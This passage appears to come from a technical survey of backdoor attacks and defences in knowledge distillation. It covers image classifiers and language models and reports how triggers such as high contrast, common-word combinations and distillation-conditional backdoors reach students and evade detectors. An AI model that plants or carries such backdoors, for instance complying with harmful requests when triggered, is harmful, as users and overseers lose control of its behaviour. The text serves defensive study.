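Some of the undefended figures are misleading. With CMI and NAYER, the undefended BadNets students had 10.0% accuracy and a 100% ASR, the scores a student would get by assigning every image to the target class. Such a student has no working backdoor in the usual sense, because the trigger doesn't change its answer. It is also useless to the attacker, because anyone who tested it on a few images would notice the problem.

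Filtering alone made these students more dangerous. With CMI and BadNets (sq), accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%, but the ASR was still 96.5%. The student now classified most ordinary images correctly and usually gave the attacker's answer when the trigger appeared. Filtering alone left the ASR above 96% in eleven of the table's twelve tests.

Ziming Hong's team explain that some synthetic images contain only faint traces of the trigger. These images are fragile enough to pass the filter but can still activate the teacher's backdoor. The team compare this to an existing attack that trains a model on weakened triggers and uses the full trigger only at test time. A student trained on the faint traces could likewise respond to the full trigger.

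Results with digits as the blocked domain are consistent with this explanation. For ResNets, filtering alone reduced the share of digits assigned to the chosen class from 76.1% to 5.4% with CMI, and from 97.9% to 6.3% with NAYER. Digits look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles, but a triggered photograph looks much like a clean one, so there may be more borderline images for the filter to miss when the teacher has a backdoor.

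The generator may also keep making such images, because a student that never learns from the robust group continues to disagree with the teacher there, and the generator is rewarded for that disagreement. ABD's shuffling at least penalises the generator for making them, which may be one reason it could stop BadNets (grid) without unlearning when the teacher was an ordinary poisoned one. Filtering can therefore be enough in some cases, but with non-transferable teachers the student must also be trained to reject the images that get through.

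Adding the forgetting term lowered the mean ASR across the twelve tests from 94.8% to 29.1%. With CMI and BadNets (sq), it fell to 3.6%. But the results varied widely between runs. With NAYER and BadNets (grid), the mean ASR was 68.5% and the standard deviation was 47.1. With a spread that wide, some runs must have blocked most of the backdoor while others let nearly all of it through, and a user who trains one student can't tell which kind of run they got.

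The sinusoidal signal remained the hardest to remove, with an ASR between 32.2% and 65.5%. The trigger itself may not be the cause, because the BadNets tests used VGG networks while the Blended and sinusoidal tests used ResNets. All three methods passed the sinusoidal trigger on at close to 100% here, although ZSKT students had hardly inherited it from an ordinary CIFAR-10 teacher. The methods and networks differ, but the attacker's training objective could well be part of the reason.

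The protection also lowered accuracy. Students with the forgetting term averaged 63.2%, compared with 71.4% for filtering alone and about 90% for the teachers. With CMI and the sinusoidal signal, the student classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. One possible cause is that the robust group includes harmless images that the teacher classifies correctly and confidently, and the forgetting term trains the student to reject those answers too. In separate tests of the term's weight λ, a large value lowered DFQ's accuracy on the ordinary task.

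### Robustness in ordinary poisoned teachers

ATEsc would be more widely useful if triggered images were also robust in ordinary poisoned teachers. Ziming Hong's team tested for this robustness by training teachers without the extra output and feature terms. Real triggered images were still much harder to push out of their class than clean images, though the difference was smaller than with non-transferable teachers. The team didn't report using ATEsc to distil from these teachers, so the results don't show whether the defence works on them.

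Research on text classifiers offers a reason to expect the signal. *RAP* (2021) argues that ordinary backdoor training teaches a model to give the target label regardless of the text around the trigger. Changing the rest of the input should then have little effect on the model's output, as long as the trigger remains.

That last condition limits how strong the test can be. *NCCR* (2025) found that the robustness of triggered images was inconsistent across attacks. It therefore uses a perturbation strong enough to destroy every trigger, which makes triggered images less robust than clean ones. With a test that strong, ATEsc's rule would sort the images the wrong way round, putting the triggered ones in the group that the student learns from.

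*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that very small triggers are a problem. Suppose a trigger δ is added to a clean image that the teacher classifies correctly. If δ is no larger than the allowed perturbation, subtracting it is also allowed and restores the clean image and its original label, so the triggered image can't be robust at that limit. For example, if a trigger changes each colour value by at most 6 levels out of 255 and ATEsc allows changes of up to 8, an allowed change can always remove the trigger, though PGD might not find it. A black-and-white patch usually changes pixels by far more than this and would survive. ATEsc should therefore work better against visible patches than against near-invisible noise, such as the ℓ2-invisible trigger in ABD's tests, but its four backdoor tests didn't include a trigger of that kind.

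A signal that is reliable on real photographs might not be reliable on synthetic images from a clean teacher. CMI's class prior rewards images that the teacher assigns confidently to one class, and some of these may be robust without containing a trigger. With a clean teacher, every image in the robust group would be a false positive, and the forgetting term would train the student to disagree with a teacher that has no backdoor. The published results don't include ATEsc on a clean teacher, so it is unknown how much accuracy a user would lose by applying it routinely.

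## Backdoors designed to survive distillation

For a user who has clean images of the right kind, distilling on them seems easier than using ABD or ATEsc, and it kept the backdoor out of the student for the ordinary triggers that Hong and colleagues tested. Those triggers were not designed to survive distillation. Other researchers have since built backdoors that are, and each one succeeds by making some assumption behind clean distillation false.

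### Why clean images should be enough

Pang and colleagues relied on the following argument for using clean data. Clean images don't contain the trigger, and without it a poisoned teacher behaves like a clean one. Its outputs on those images therefore carry no information about the backdoor, so a student that learns from them won't respond to the trigger.

Each of these steps can fail. Ordinary photographs may contain the trigger if it is a common property of photographs rather than something like a checkerboard in the corner. A poisoned teacher can choose the right class for every clean image and still differ from a clean teacher in the small probabilities it gives to the other classes. A student that never learned the backdoor may still respond to the trigger if it is a pattern that fools most networks. The user's images may also look clean but be poisoned.

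### A trigger that clean photographs already contain

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, used high contrast as the trigger. They measure contrast by the variance of an image's grey levels,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(G_j-\bar G\big)^2,$$

where n is the number of pixels, G_j is the grey level of pixel j and Ḡ is the average. Four pixels with levels 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of about 0.013. Stretching them to 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 raises it to 0.12. The poisoned teacher gives the attacker's class to any image whose variance is above a threshold, so the attacker can activate the backdoor by increasing a picture's contrast.

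In this attack, the attacker tampers with a small part of the teacher's training data, usually 1%, and can't change the images used for distillation. The backdoor still reaches the student because some of those trusted images already have enough contrast to trigger it. If 1% of 10,000 trusted images are above the contrast threshold, the teacher gives the attacker's answer for about 100 of them, and the student learns from those answers.

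Liu and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 teacher in four settings. Four other attacks, including WaNet, had ASRs of 79% to 99% in the teacher and 3.5% or less in every student. INK hardly weakened. One version of it changes the labels of poisoned training images, and the other leaves them correct:

| Student | CIFAR-10, labels changed | CIFAR-10, labels correct | Traffic signs, labels changed | Traffic signs, labels correct |
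|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, same dataset | 99.5% | 94.3% | 85.3% | 96.0% |
| GoogLeNet, same dataset | 99.8% | 95.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Same design, CINIC-10 images | 99.1% | 98.8% | – | – |
| Same design, similar task | 99.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds downsized images from ImageNet, so the backdoor survived a change of dataset too. Liu and colleagues report an ASR of over 98% for INK after distillation, but this holds only for the version with changed labels, and not in every setting.

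They also offer a proof that contrast has much the same distribution in every dataset, but it treats pixels as independent draws from a normal distribution. If pixels were like that, the variances of CIFAR-sized images would have a standard deviation of only about 4% of their mean, and few photographs would have unusual contrast. Real photographs contain skies, fur and shadows, so their contrast varies far more, which makes the experiments better evidence than the proof.

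Several defences failed against INK. Adding noise, distorting the images or rescaling them left the ASR above 93% on CIFAR-10 and above 75% on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse gave the poisoned models about the same score as a clean one. Fine-pruning didn't lower the ASR, probably because it removes neurons that clean images rarely use, and clean images with naturally high contrast would keep the backdoor's neurons active.

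Liu and colleagues didn't test either part of ABD, so what follows is inference. Higher contrast strengthens the response to edges and textures across the whole image, which probably involves many channels, while the Shuffling Vaccine relies on a backdoor using only a few. ZSKT could also cause ABD's check to reject a good shuffle, which can happen when a large share of the images are suspicious. ZSKT's high-frequency images are likely to have high variance, so many of them might activate the backdoor.

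Self-Retrospection may miss the trigger too, because stretching the contrast changes each image differently. But an added pattern can also raise the contrast. If a picture has a variance of 0.04 and the pattern alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 independently of the picture's light and dark areas, the sum has a variance of about 0.08. The search might therefore activate INK's backdoor without reproducing its usual trigger, if the limit on the pattern's size is large enough.

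Language models have a similar weakness. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* reports that most existing triggers don't pass to students, but triggers made of common word fragments do.

### Clean outputs that carry a backdoor

INK's trigger is in the clean data, but Wang and Zhao (2025) showed in *BackWeak* that a backdoor can also reach a student through photographs that don't contain its trigger. They gently fine-tune a clean teacher to respond to a faint pattern. They call the pattern weak because adding it to images makes a clean model choose the target class at most about ten percentage points more often. Without this limit, the student might respond to the pattern only because it fools networks in general.

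The paper's most informative experiment varied the size of the fine-tuning updates. With large updates, the trigger worked on 100% of images in the teacher but only 3.6% in the student. With much smaller updates, it worked on 99.9% in the teacher and 97.4% in the student. Two teachers with almost identical attack success rates can therefore produce students with very different ones.

Wang and Zhao suggest that large updates make the teacher learn the trigger as an isolated exception, which doesn't change its outputs on clean images. In their view, small updates blend the trigger into features the teacher also uses for clean images, so those outputs shift slightly. If so, Hong and colleagues' students distilled on clean images may have avoided the backdoor because their teachers learned it in the ordinary way, as an exception.

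The ASR also rose with the weight given to the teacher's outputs, which supports the idea that the signal is in those outputs. It was 18.5% at a weight of 0.1, when the student relied mostly on correct labels, 97.4% at 0.5, and 99.5% at 0.9. A data-free student has no correct labels, so it would lack this protection.

Temperature had a similar effect, with an ASR of 21.1% at a temperature of 1 and 96.0% at 3. Higher temperatures magnify differences between small probabilities. Suppose a clean teacher assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.949 for cat, 0.050 for dog and 0.001 for truck, and a poisoned one assigns 0.947, 0.050 and 0.003. At a temperature of 5, the probability of truck becomes 0.14 for the clean teacher and 0.17 for the poisoned one. Discarding the finer probabilities hadn't helped against the triggers that Pang and colleagues tested, but BackWeak seems to depend more on those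 probabilities.

If the poisoned teacher raised the probability of "truck" equally for every photograph, the student would learn a slight preference for trucks and nothing about the trigger. The increase presumably has to be larger for images with features related to the trigger. Wang and Zhao infer the signal from the students' behaviour and don't show which photographs carry it, so the explanation is still incomplete.

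The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes, with separate images for the attacker and the user. Students learned from a ResNet-34 by copying its output probabilities, its inner features or the relationships it finds between images. These were the students' ASRs:

| Dataset and what the student copied | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outputs | 97.5% | 93.1% | 99.2% |
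| CIFAR-10, features | 99.0% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, relationships | 97.9% | 60.8% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-50, outputs | 81.4% | 69.7% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-50, features | 97.1% | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet-50, relationships | 95.8% | 78.9% | 94.6% |

On clean models, the same trigger's success rate never exceeded 6%. The attack lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than three percentage points on either dataset, too little for most users to notice.

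A plain white square 5 pixels wide also survived distillation on CIFAR-10, with ASRs between 75.3% and 91.4%, whereas none of the small patches in Hong and colleagues' tests survived distillation on clean images. The two sets of tests used different networks, but the comparison suggests that how the attacker trains the teacher can matter more than the trigger. The square's survival also counts against the condition in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that a student inherits a backdoor from clean data only if the trigger occurs there naturally.

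Wang and Zhao tried two defences. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by increasing amounts and flags the image if the prediction stays unusually stable. It couldn't separate triggered images from clean ones. Repairing the teacher with neural attention distillation removed the backdoor. Students of the repaired teachers had ASRs between 3.2% and 9.8%, about the same as clean students. The repair cut the teachers' accuracy from 86–88% to 63–77%, but their students still reached 84–86%, presumably because the students also had correct labels. Neural attention distillation is therefore a workable defence against this attack for someone with clean, labelled images.

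The BackWeak paper tests neither part of ABD. The Shuffling Vaccine probably wouldn't help much, because it suppresses images that resemble a trigger, and BackWeak's backdoor reaches the student through images that don't. If many of these images each carry a little of the signal, there is no small group of suspicious ones to suppress. Self-Retrospection is more likely to help, because BackWeak's trigger is the kind it searches for, a faint pattern that works on most images. The success of neural attention distillation also suggests that the backdoor is fragile, though Self-Retrospection would have to remove it without clean images or labels.

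### Triggers that fool clean students too

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced ADBA, the first backdoor attack designed for distillation. The attacker simulates distillation with a stand-in student and adjusts both the teacher and the trigger. Across several student designs, the average attack success rate was 95.9% on handwritten digits, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on traffic signs. When the distillation settings varied, the average on CIFAR-10 was 92.4%.

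These numbers don't show that the students inherited a backdoor. Wang and Zhao rebuilt ADBA, whose code isn't public, and tried its trigger on models that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 94.4% of images in a clean ResNet-34 and on 95% to 96% in students distilled from it. Poisoning the teacher made little difference because the trigger was acting as a universal perturbation, which works without a backdoor.

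On ImageNet-50, the same trigger had almost no effect on clean models. The backdoor passed to students, but planting it reduced the teacher's accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%, and few people would have used a teacher that inaccurate. Wang and Zhao had made the trigger fainter than any the original paper tested, which may have made the backdoor harder to plant.

Wang and Zhao also weakened the trigger on CIFAR-10 until it had no effect on a clean teacher. The students' ASRs then fell to between 6.7% and 19.0%, and they conclude that ADBA depends on the trigger's ability to fool clean models. But the poisoned teacher's own ASR had fallen to 8.1%. The attack had failed before distillation began, so the test provides little evidence of how distillation would affect a working backdoor.

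An attacker can exploit the student whether it inherited the backdoor or the trigger also fools clean networks, but the remedies differ. In the second case, replacing the teacher or blocking the transfer won't protect the student. The Shuffling Vaccine should therefore fail against ADBA on CIFAR-10. Self-Retrospection might do better, since its search doesn't depend on where the student's weakness came from. Both predictions are inferences, because although ADBA appeared two years before ABD, Hong and colleagues didn't include it among their ten attacks, and Wang and Zhao didn't test ABD against it.

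### A backdoor that is dormant in the teacher

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can acquire a backdoor even when the teacher passes a backdoor detector and the images used for distillation are clean. The paper's attack, SCAR, produces a teacher that classifies triggered images correctly but whose students misclassify them. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a distillation-conditional backdoor because it becomes active only through distillation.

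Like ADBA, SCAR simulates a student while training the teacher. The training rewards the teacher for correct answers with and without the trigger, and rewards the simulated student for outputting the attacker's target class when the trigger is present. Beforehand, the attacker optimises the trigger to fool both a clean teacher and a student distilled from it.

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for a ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-10 and for students trained to copy its outputs. It includes two reduced versions of SCAR and a simpler attack that fine-tunes an ADBA teacher to hide the backdoor.

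| Attack | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | 1.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% |
| SCAR without the simulated student | 2.6% | 82.9% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| SCAR with a plain white patch | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| ADBA, then hidden | 6.9% | 92.9% | 81.0% | 30.6% |

On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, SCAR's teacher had an attack success rate of 2.1%, while its students' rates ranged from 53.0% to 92.0% across three kinds of distillation. The attack was also easier to notice on this dataset, because the teacher's accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 70.1% for a clean teacher.

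Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in the ResNet-50 or in a vision transformer. In a VGG-19 it flagged two classes, neither of which was the target. SCALE-UP also failed, because predictions on triggered images were no more stable than those on clean ones. Both detectors rely on the teacher responding to the trigger, which this teacher hardly does.

Wang and Zhao argue that the trigger fools ordinary networks, the attacker trains the teacher to resist it, and distillation on clean images fails to pass on that resistance. This would explain how a student can respond to the trigger when its teacher doesn't, without having learned that response. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version of SCAR without the simulated student. When they limited the trigger to changes of 8 levels out of 255, it worked on only 4.5% of images in a student that copied the teacher's outputs. At 32 levels it worked on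 87.1%, but it also made a clean teacher choose the target class about 90 percentage points more often. With BackWeak's weak trigger instead, the students' attack success rates were just over 2%.

SCAR's results partly support this account, because the attack collapsed when a plain white patch replaced the optimised trigger. But including the simulated student raised the ASR from 31.4% to 86.3% for EfficientViT, so the full method does more than hide a strong perturbation. Wang and Zhao didn't test the full method with a weak trigger, which would be the fairest way to decide how much of SCAR is a true backdoor.

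Chen, Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% for clean teachers and their students. That is hard to reconcile with a trigger optimised to fool clean models, unless they measured the 0% with a different trigger or none. Testing SCAR's trigger on clean students would show how much the poisoned teacher adds to the attack's success rate.

Chen, Li and colleagues recommend checking the student even when the teacher has passed, and that advice holds under either explanation. It is also a reason to prefer Self-Retrospection to the Shuffling Vaccine, though SCAR's main experiments test neither defence, so this too is inference. A teacher that ignores the trigger should treat a triggered image like any clean image, which leaves shuffling nothing to detect. Self-Retrospection searches the student, where the trigger is active. It assumes that the trigger is the same limited pattern added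 to every image, which is true of SCAR. But if the student is vulnerable to many such patterns, a short period of unlearning may remove its vulnerability to only some of them.

### A clean teacher and poisoned images

An attacker can also tamper with the distillation images instead of the teacher. A clean teacher normally gives some protection against this. If someone adds a white square to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still classifies it as a deer, and its outputs counteract the false label. The attack by Ma, described earlier, overcomes this protection by altering the image until the clean teacher also classifies it as a frog.

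Ma tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes. The teachers were ResNet-18s and a small vision transformer, and the students were smaller networks of the same two kinds. The trigger covered about 1% of each image. Ma reports high attack success rates with little loss of accuracy, and found that the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 10%. In the experiments, this rate is a share of the source class, so on CIFAR-10 it would mean 500 altered deer images, or 1% of the size of the training set.

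This teacher has no backdoor, so no detector can find one in it. Filtering out images on which the teacher and the label disagree won't work either, because the two agree. A person could spot a deer labelled "frog", but distillation often uses unlabelled images, which have no label to check against the picture.

This attack requires the attacker to tamper with the training images, which data-free distillation may prevent. ZSKT and CMI generate their training images from noise, so an attacker can't add any. With OOD patches, the attacker would have to supply the source photograph or the ready-made patches.

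If poisoned images did get in, the filters would probably miss them, though nobody appears to have tested this. Images altered just enough to change the teacher's answer tend to lie near the boundary between two classes. Shuffling the channels or adding ATEsc's small perturbations would often change the answer again, so neither method would flag the images. Self-Retrospection could still find the white square in the student, because an added pattern can imitate it. But if the square works only on deer, it affects about a tenth of a typical batch, and the search may instead find a pattern that affects more images.

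### Attacks against the premises of each defence

The column headings below give the premise behind each defence, and the cells show how well the defence works against each attack. "Tested" means that someone ran the experiment, and "inferred" means that the verdict was reasoned from the premise alone. The tests of INK, BackWeak and SCAR used real images for distillation, so it is also unknown how well these backdoors pass through synthetic images or patches.

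| Attack | Clean images carry no trace of the backdoor | The teacher reveals the backdoor to a detector | Triggered predictions survive a shuffle (Shuffling Vaccine) | One added pattern imitates the trigger (Self-Retrospection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triggers | Tested: works | Tested: usually works | Tested: works for BadNets (grid), partly for Trojan WM | Tested: weak for BadNets (grid), partly works for Trojan WM |
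| Non-transferable teachers | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: fails | Tested together with shuffling: fails |
| INK | Tested: fails | Tested: Neural Cleanse fails | Inferred: probably fails | Inferred: could go either way |
| BackWeak | Tested: fails | Tested: SCALE-UP fails | Inferred: probably fails | Inferred: may work |
| ADBA | Tested: fails | Unknown | Inferred: fails where the trigger fools clean models | Inferred: may work |
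| SCAR | Tested: fails | Tested: Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP fail | Inferred: probably fails | Inferred: may partly work |
| Poisoned images, clean teacher | Inferred: works only if the images really are clean | Inferred: can't work | Inferred: probably fails | Inferred: may work, less likely if the trigger affects one class |

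## What carries over to language models

The defences described so far protect image classifiers, but many developers now distil language models, often from a teacher that someone else trained and posted online. These students can also inherit backdoors, though in different ways, and both parts of ABD would need redesigning for language models.

### Tokens in, sequences out

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each input token into a vector of numbers (an embedding), passes the vectors through its layers, and gives every token in the list a probability of coming next. To write a response, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

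A student can learn from such a teacher in two ways. In text distillation, also called sequence distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student learns to predict them. In probability distillation, the student minimises the same KL divergence as an image student, but computed on the full set of next-token probabilities at each position in the response and summed over all positions.

Suppose a word in the prompt raises the probability that the teacher starts with a refusal from 0.1% to 2%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from that 2% on every prompt containing the word, while a student trained on the teacher's text gets an ordinary response 98 times out of 100. If the teacher samples its responses at random, refusals will still make up about 2% of the responses over many such prompts, so the text carries the same signal with much more noise.

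People who distill language models seldom need to generate surrogate data, because they can easily download large public collections of instructions. Their situation is closer to distilling an image model on clean photographs than to ZSKT.

Self-Retrospection depends on changing pixels by small amounts, which can't be done with tokens. Searching through whole tokens is possible but slow. Google's Gemma 3 models have about 262,000 text tokens, so there are roughly 18 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and the defender also doesn't know where in the prompt the trigger goes.

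The Shuffling Vaccine has no obvious equivalent either, because most of today's language models are transformers, which have no convolutional channels. A defender could shuffle the neurons inside a layer, or the attention heads that move information between tokens, but it is unknown whether a backdoor would survive this better than ordinary behaviour would. The suspicion score would also need changing, because it compares one prediction per image, while a language model's response contains many predictions, each depending on the tokens before it. No published work appears to have tested channel shuffling or Self-Retrospection in language-model distillation.

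### Rare triggers and common words

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues first tested whether existing backdoors survive probability distillation. They distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the public instruction dataset Alpaca. Each trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The ASR is the share of 300 such requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by another language model.

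| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% |

The students also gave harmful answers to between 1.3% and 4.3% of requests without the trigger, so the triggers had little or no effect. Five of the six backdoors were already weak in the teacher, so the drop from 93.3% to 2.0% is the most convincing result. De Muri and colleagues explain that the trigger words rarely occur in Alpaca, so the student gets no information about how the teacher responds to them.

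The T-MTB attack uses a combination of common words as its trigger. For Alpaca, the words were "following", "given" and "sentence". Each appears in thousands of Alpaca's instructions, but only 128 contain all three. The attacker trains the teacher to misbehave when all three are present and removes every instruction containing any of them from the clean training data. The teacher therefore sees no clean examples in which one of the words alone is harmless. During distillation, a single word shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the unwanted behaviour, and the student learns this shift from thousands of prompts.

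De Muri and colleagues tested two behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French. Each cell gives the student's rate of the behaviour with and without the trigger, after distillation on Alpaca. The teachers' attack success rates were between 82.9% and 99.0%.

| Teacher → student | Harmful answers | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% / 1.9% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
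| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

The French results are the clearest evidence of an inherited backdoor. The Mistral student gave harmful answers equally often with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training without acquiring a working backdoor. The Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, but this is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems because the rate was already 45.3% without the trigger.

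Most of the transfer came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because there were so many of them, rather than from the 128 instructions that contain the whole trigger. De Muri and colleagues found this by starting with instructions containing none of the words, then adding those with three, two and finally one. This resembles INK's use of contrast that clean photographs already contain, except that here the clean data contains only pieces of the trigger.

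The attacker only has to guess roughly which instructions the user will choose for distillation. Words chosen for Alpaca gave a French ASR of 50.2% after distillation on programming instructions and 13.4% after distillation on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Choosing words from all three datasets raised the harmful-answer ASR on ShareGPT from 7.8% to 59.9%.

The student's training settings also affect the ASR. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a higher learning rate raised the harmful-answer ASR from 22.9% to 48.2%. The student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 60% to 58%, so a user would have little warning.

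*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) presents an earlier attack that was also designed to pass from teacher to student. De Muri and colleagues describe it as an attack on text classification that assumes the attacker knows the distillation data.

### Lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can acquire a trait from text unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. After fine-tuning on these lists, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works as long as both models come from the same base model, plausibly because they share the same accidental connections between numbers and owls, so training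 on the numbers changes both in similar ways.

Later work has relaxed this condition but also cast doubt on how reliably the effect occurs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when a prompt gave the teacher its bias, the bias transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is typically absent when training updates all the student's weights, but can be strong with LoRA.

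A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, whereas a preference for a favourite animal can influence a model's output at any time. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass through the same kind of data. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them into students using either 3,000 number lists or 3,000 general instructions from Dolly, a public dataset. With each dataset, students learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. No student saw an example of the backdoor.

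The table shows how often students refused requests containing a T-MTB-style trigger (the words "name", "difference" and "many"). The last row gives the average refusal rate across this trigger and three rarer ones.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Instructions, text | Instructions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
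| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Mean, all students and triggers | 2.2% | 2.1% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 31.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's text inherited essentially none of the backdoor, while those trained on its probabilities on general instructions inherited a lot of it. The larger students had the same design as their teachers and inherited more, but we can't tell from this comparison how much was due to size and how much to shared starting weights.

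Training on the teacher's probabilities for number lists usually transferred little of the backdoor. The exception was the Gemma-4B student, which refused 35.0% of triggered requests when the trigger was the number 86465, compared with 2.0% for the T-MTB-style trigger. As with image triggers, a backdoor seems to transfer more easily when the training data resembles the trigger. However, Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

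Rare triggers also transferred here, which conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' results. With distillation on probabilities and instruction data, "BadMagic" produced refusals 41.5% of the time in Gemma-4B. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to text distillation, but De Muri and colleagues also used probabilities. The type of behaviour may matter more than the distillation method. Safety-trained models can already refuse, so a student may need a weaker signal to refuse more often than to start complying with harmful requests.

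Whether a backdoor transfers through text may also depend on the amount of text. *Beyond Owls* describes a teacher that answers in French whenever the prompt includes a female name. Three students learned this rule from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number lists. Another student, trained only on sampled text, answered in French for up to 17.0% of prompts with female names, but never for prompts with male names or no name. It needed 4.5 million lists, and the behaviour first appeared after about 3.4 million. This would be expected if text carries the same signal with more noise. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 lists and updated all the students' weights, a setting in which Feng and colleagues seldom found subliminal learning.

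Mansurov and colleagues contrast backdoors with knowledge of exam questions, which they say passed through all four channels. The evidence for this is thin on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The smaller Qwen student gained 3.5 points from number lists written by a teacher trained on the questions and 2.0 points from lists written by a teacher that wasn't, a difference of 1.5 points. On ARC, a school-science test, the difference was a more convincing 8.9 points.

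### When the prompts contain the trigger

An attacker may also be able to slip triggered prompts into a public collection that users download for distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a rare trigger, "tq", which made the teacher refuse. They distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

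With "tq" at the end of the prompt, the fully distilled Qwen student refused 95% of the time. A student trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of the time, so text can transfer a backdoor well when the teacher's responses show it. A third student, trained on human-written answers with the attacker's refusal attached to the 150 triggered prompts, refused only about 10% of the time. Llama and Gemma students trained the same way refused between 87% and 93% of the time. They picked up the backdoor without a poisoned teacher, so checking the teacher wouldn't have protected them.

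The student's backdoor can also respond less often than its teacher's to variations of the trigger. The Qwen teachers refused after 99% of other two-letter endings, such as "zx", while their students refused after 44%. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of the prompt refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle, but their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

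Sumit and colleagues found no transfer when none of the prompts contained the trigger, but they counted only responses that began with the exact refusal the attacker had chosen. By a similar count, every student in Mansurov and colleagues' tests would have scored 0.0%, including one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students refused in their own words. Sumit and colleagues' students didn't learn the attacker's sentence, but they may still have learned to refuse in other words.

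### Searching inside the model

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the language-model method most similar to Self-Retrospection, and two researchers who worked on ABD, Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia, helped develop it. It searches for a disturbance to the model's inner vectors instead of its input. Different triggers shifted these vectors in a fairly uniform direction, so a defender can imitate a trigger by adding one pattern to them, without knowing the trigger's words, length or position.

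BEEAR uses the same search-then-train scheme as Self-Retrospection, but the defender specifies the unwanted behaviour. The search finds

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-L\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

Here F(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the vectors of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers, and L is the cross-entropy loss. For harmful requests, the bad response is the word "Sure" and the safe response is a refusal. Suppose the loss is 6.0 for "Sure" and 0.2 for the refusal, a difference of 5.8. The search looks for a δ that lowers this difference, such as one that changes the losses to 0.5 and 5.0, a difference of −4.5. BEEAR then trains the model to give safe responses with δ present and to keep answering ordinary prompts well.

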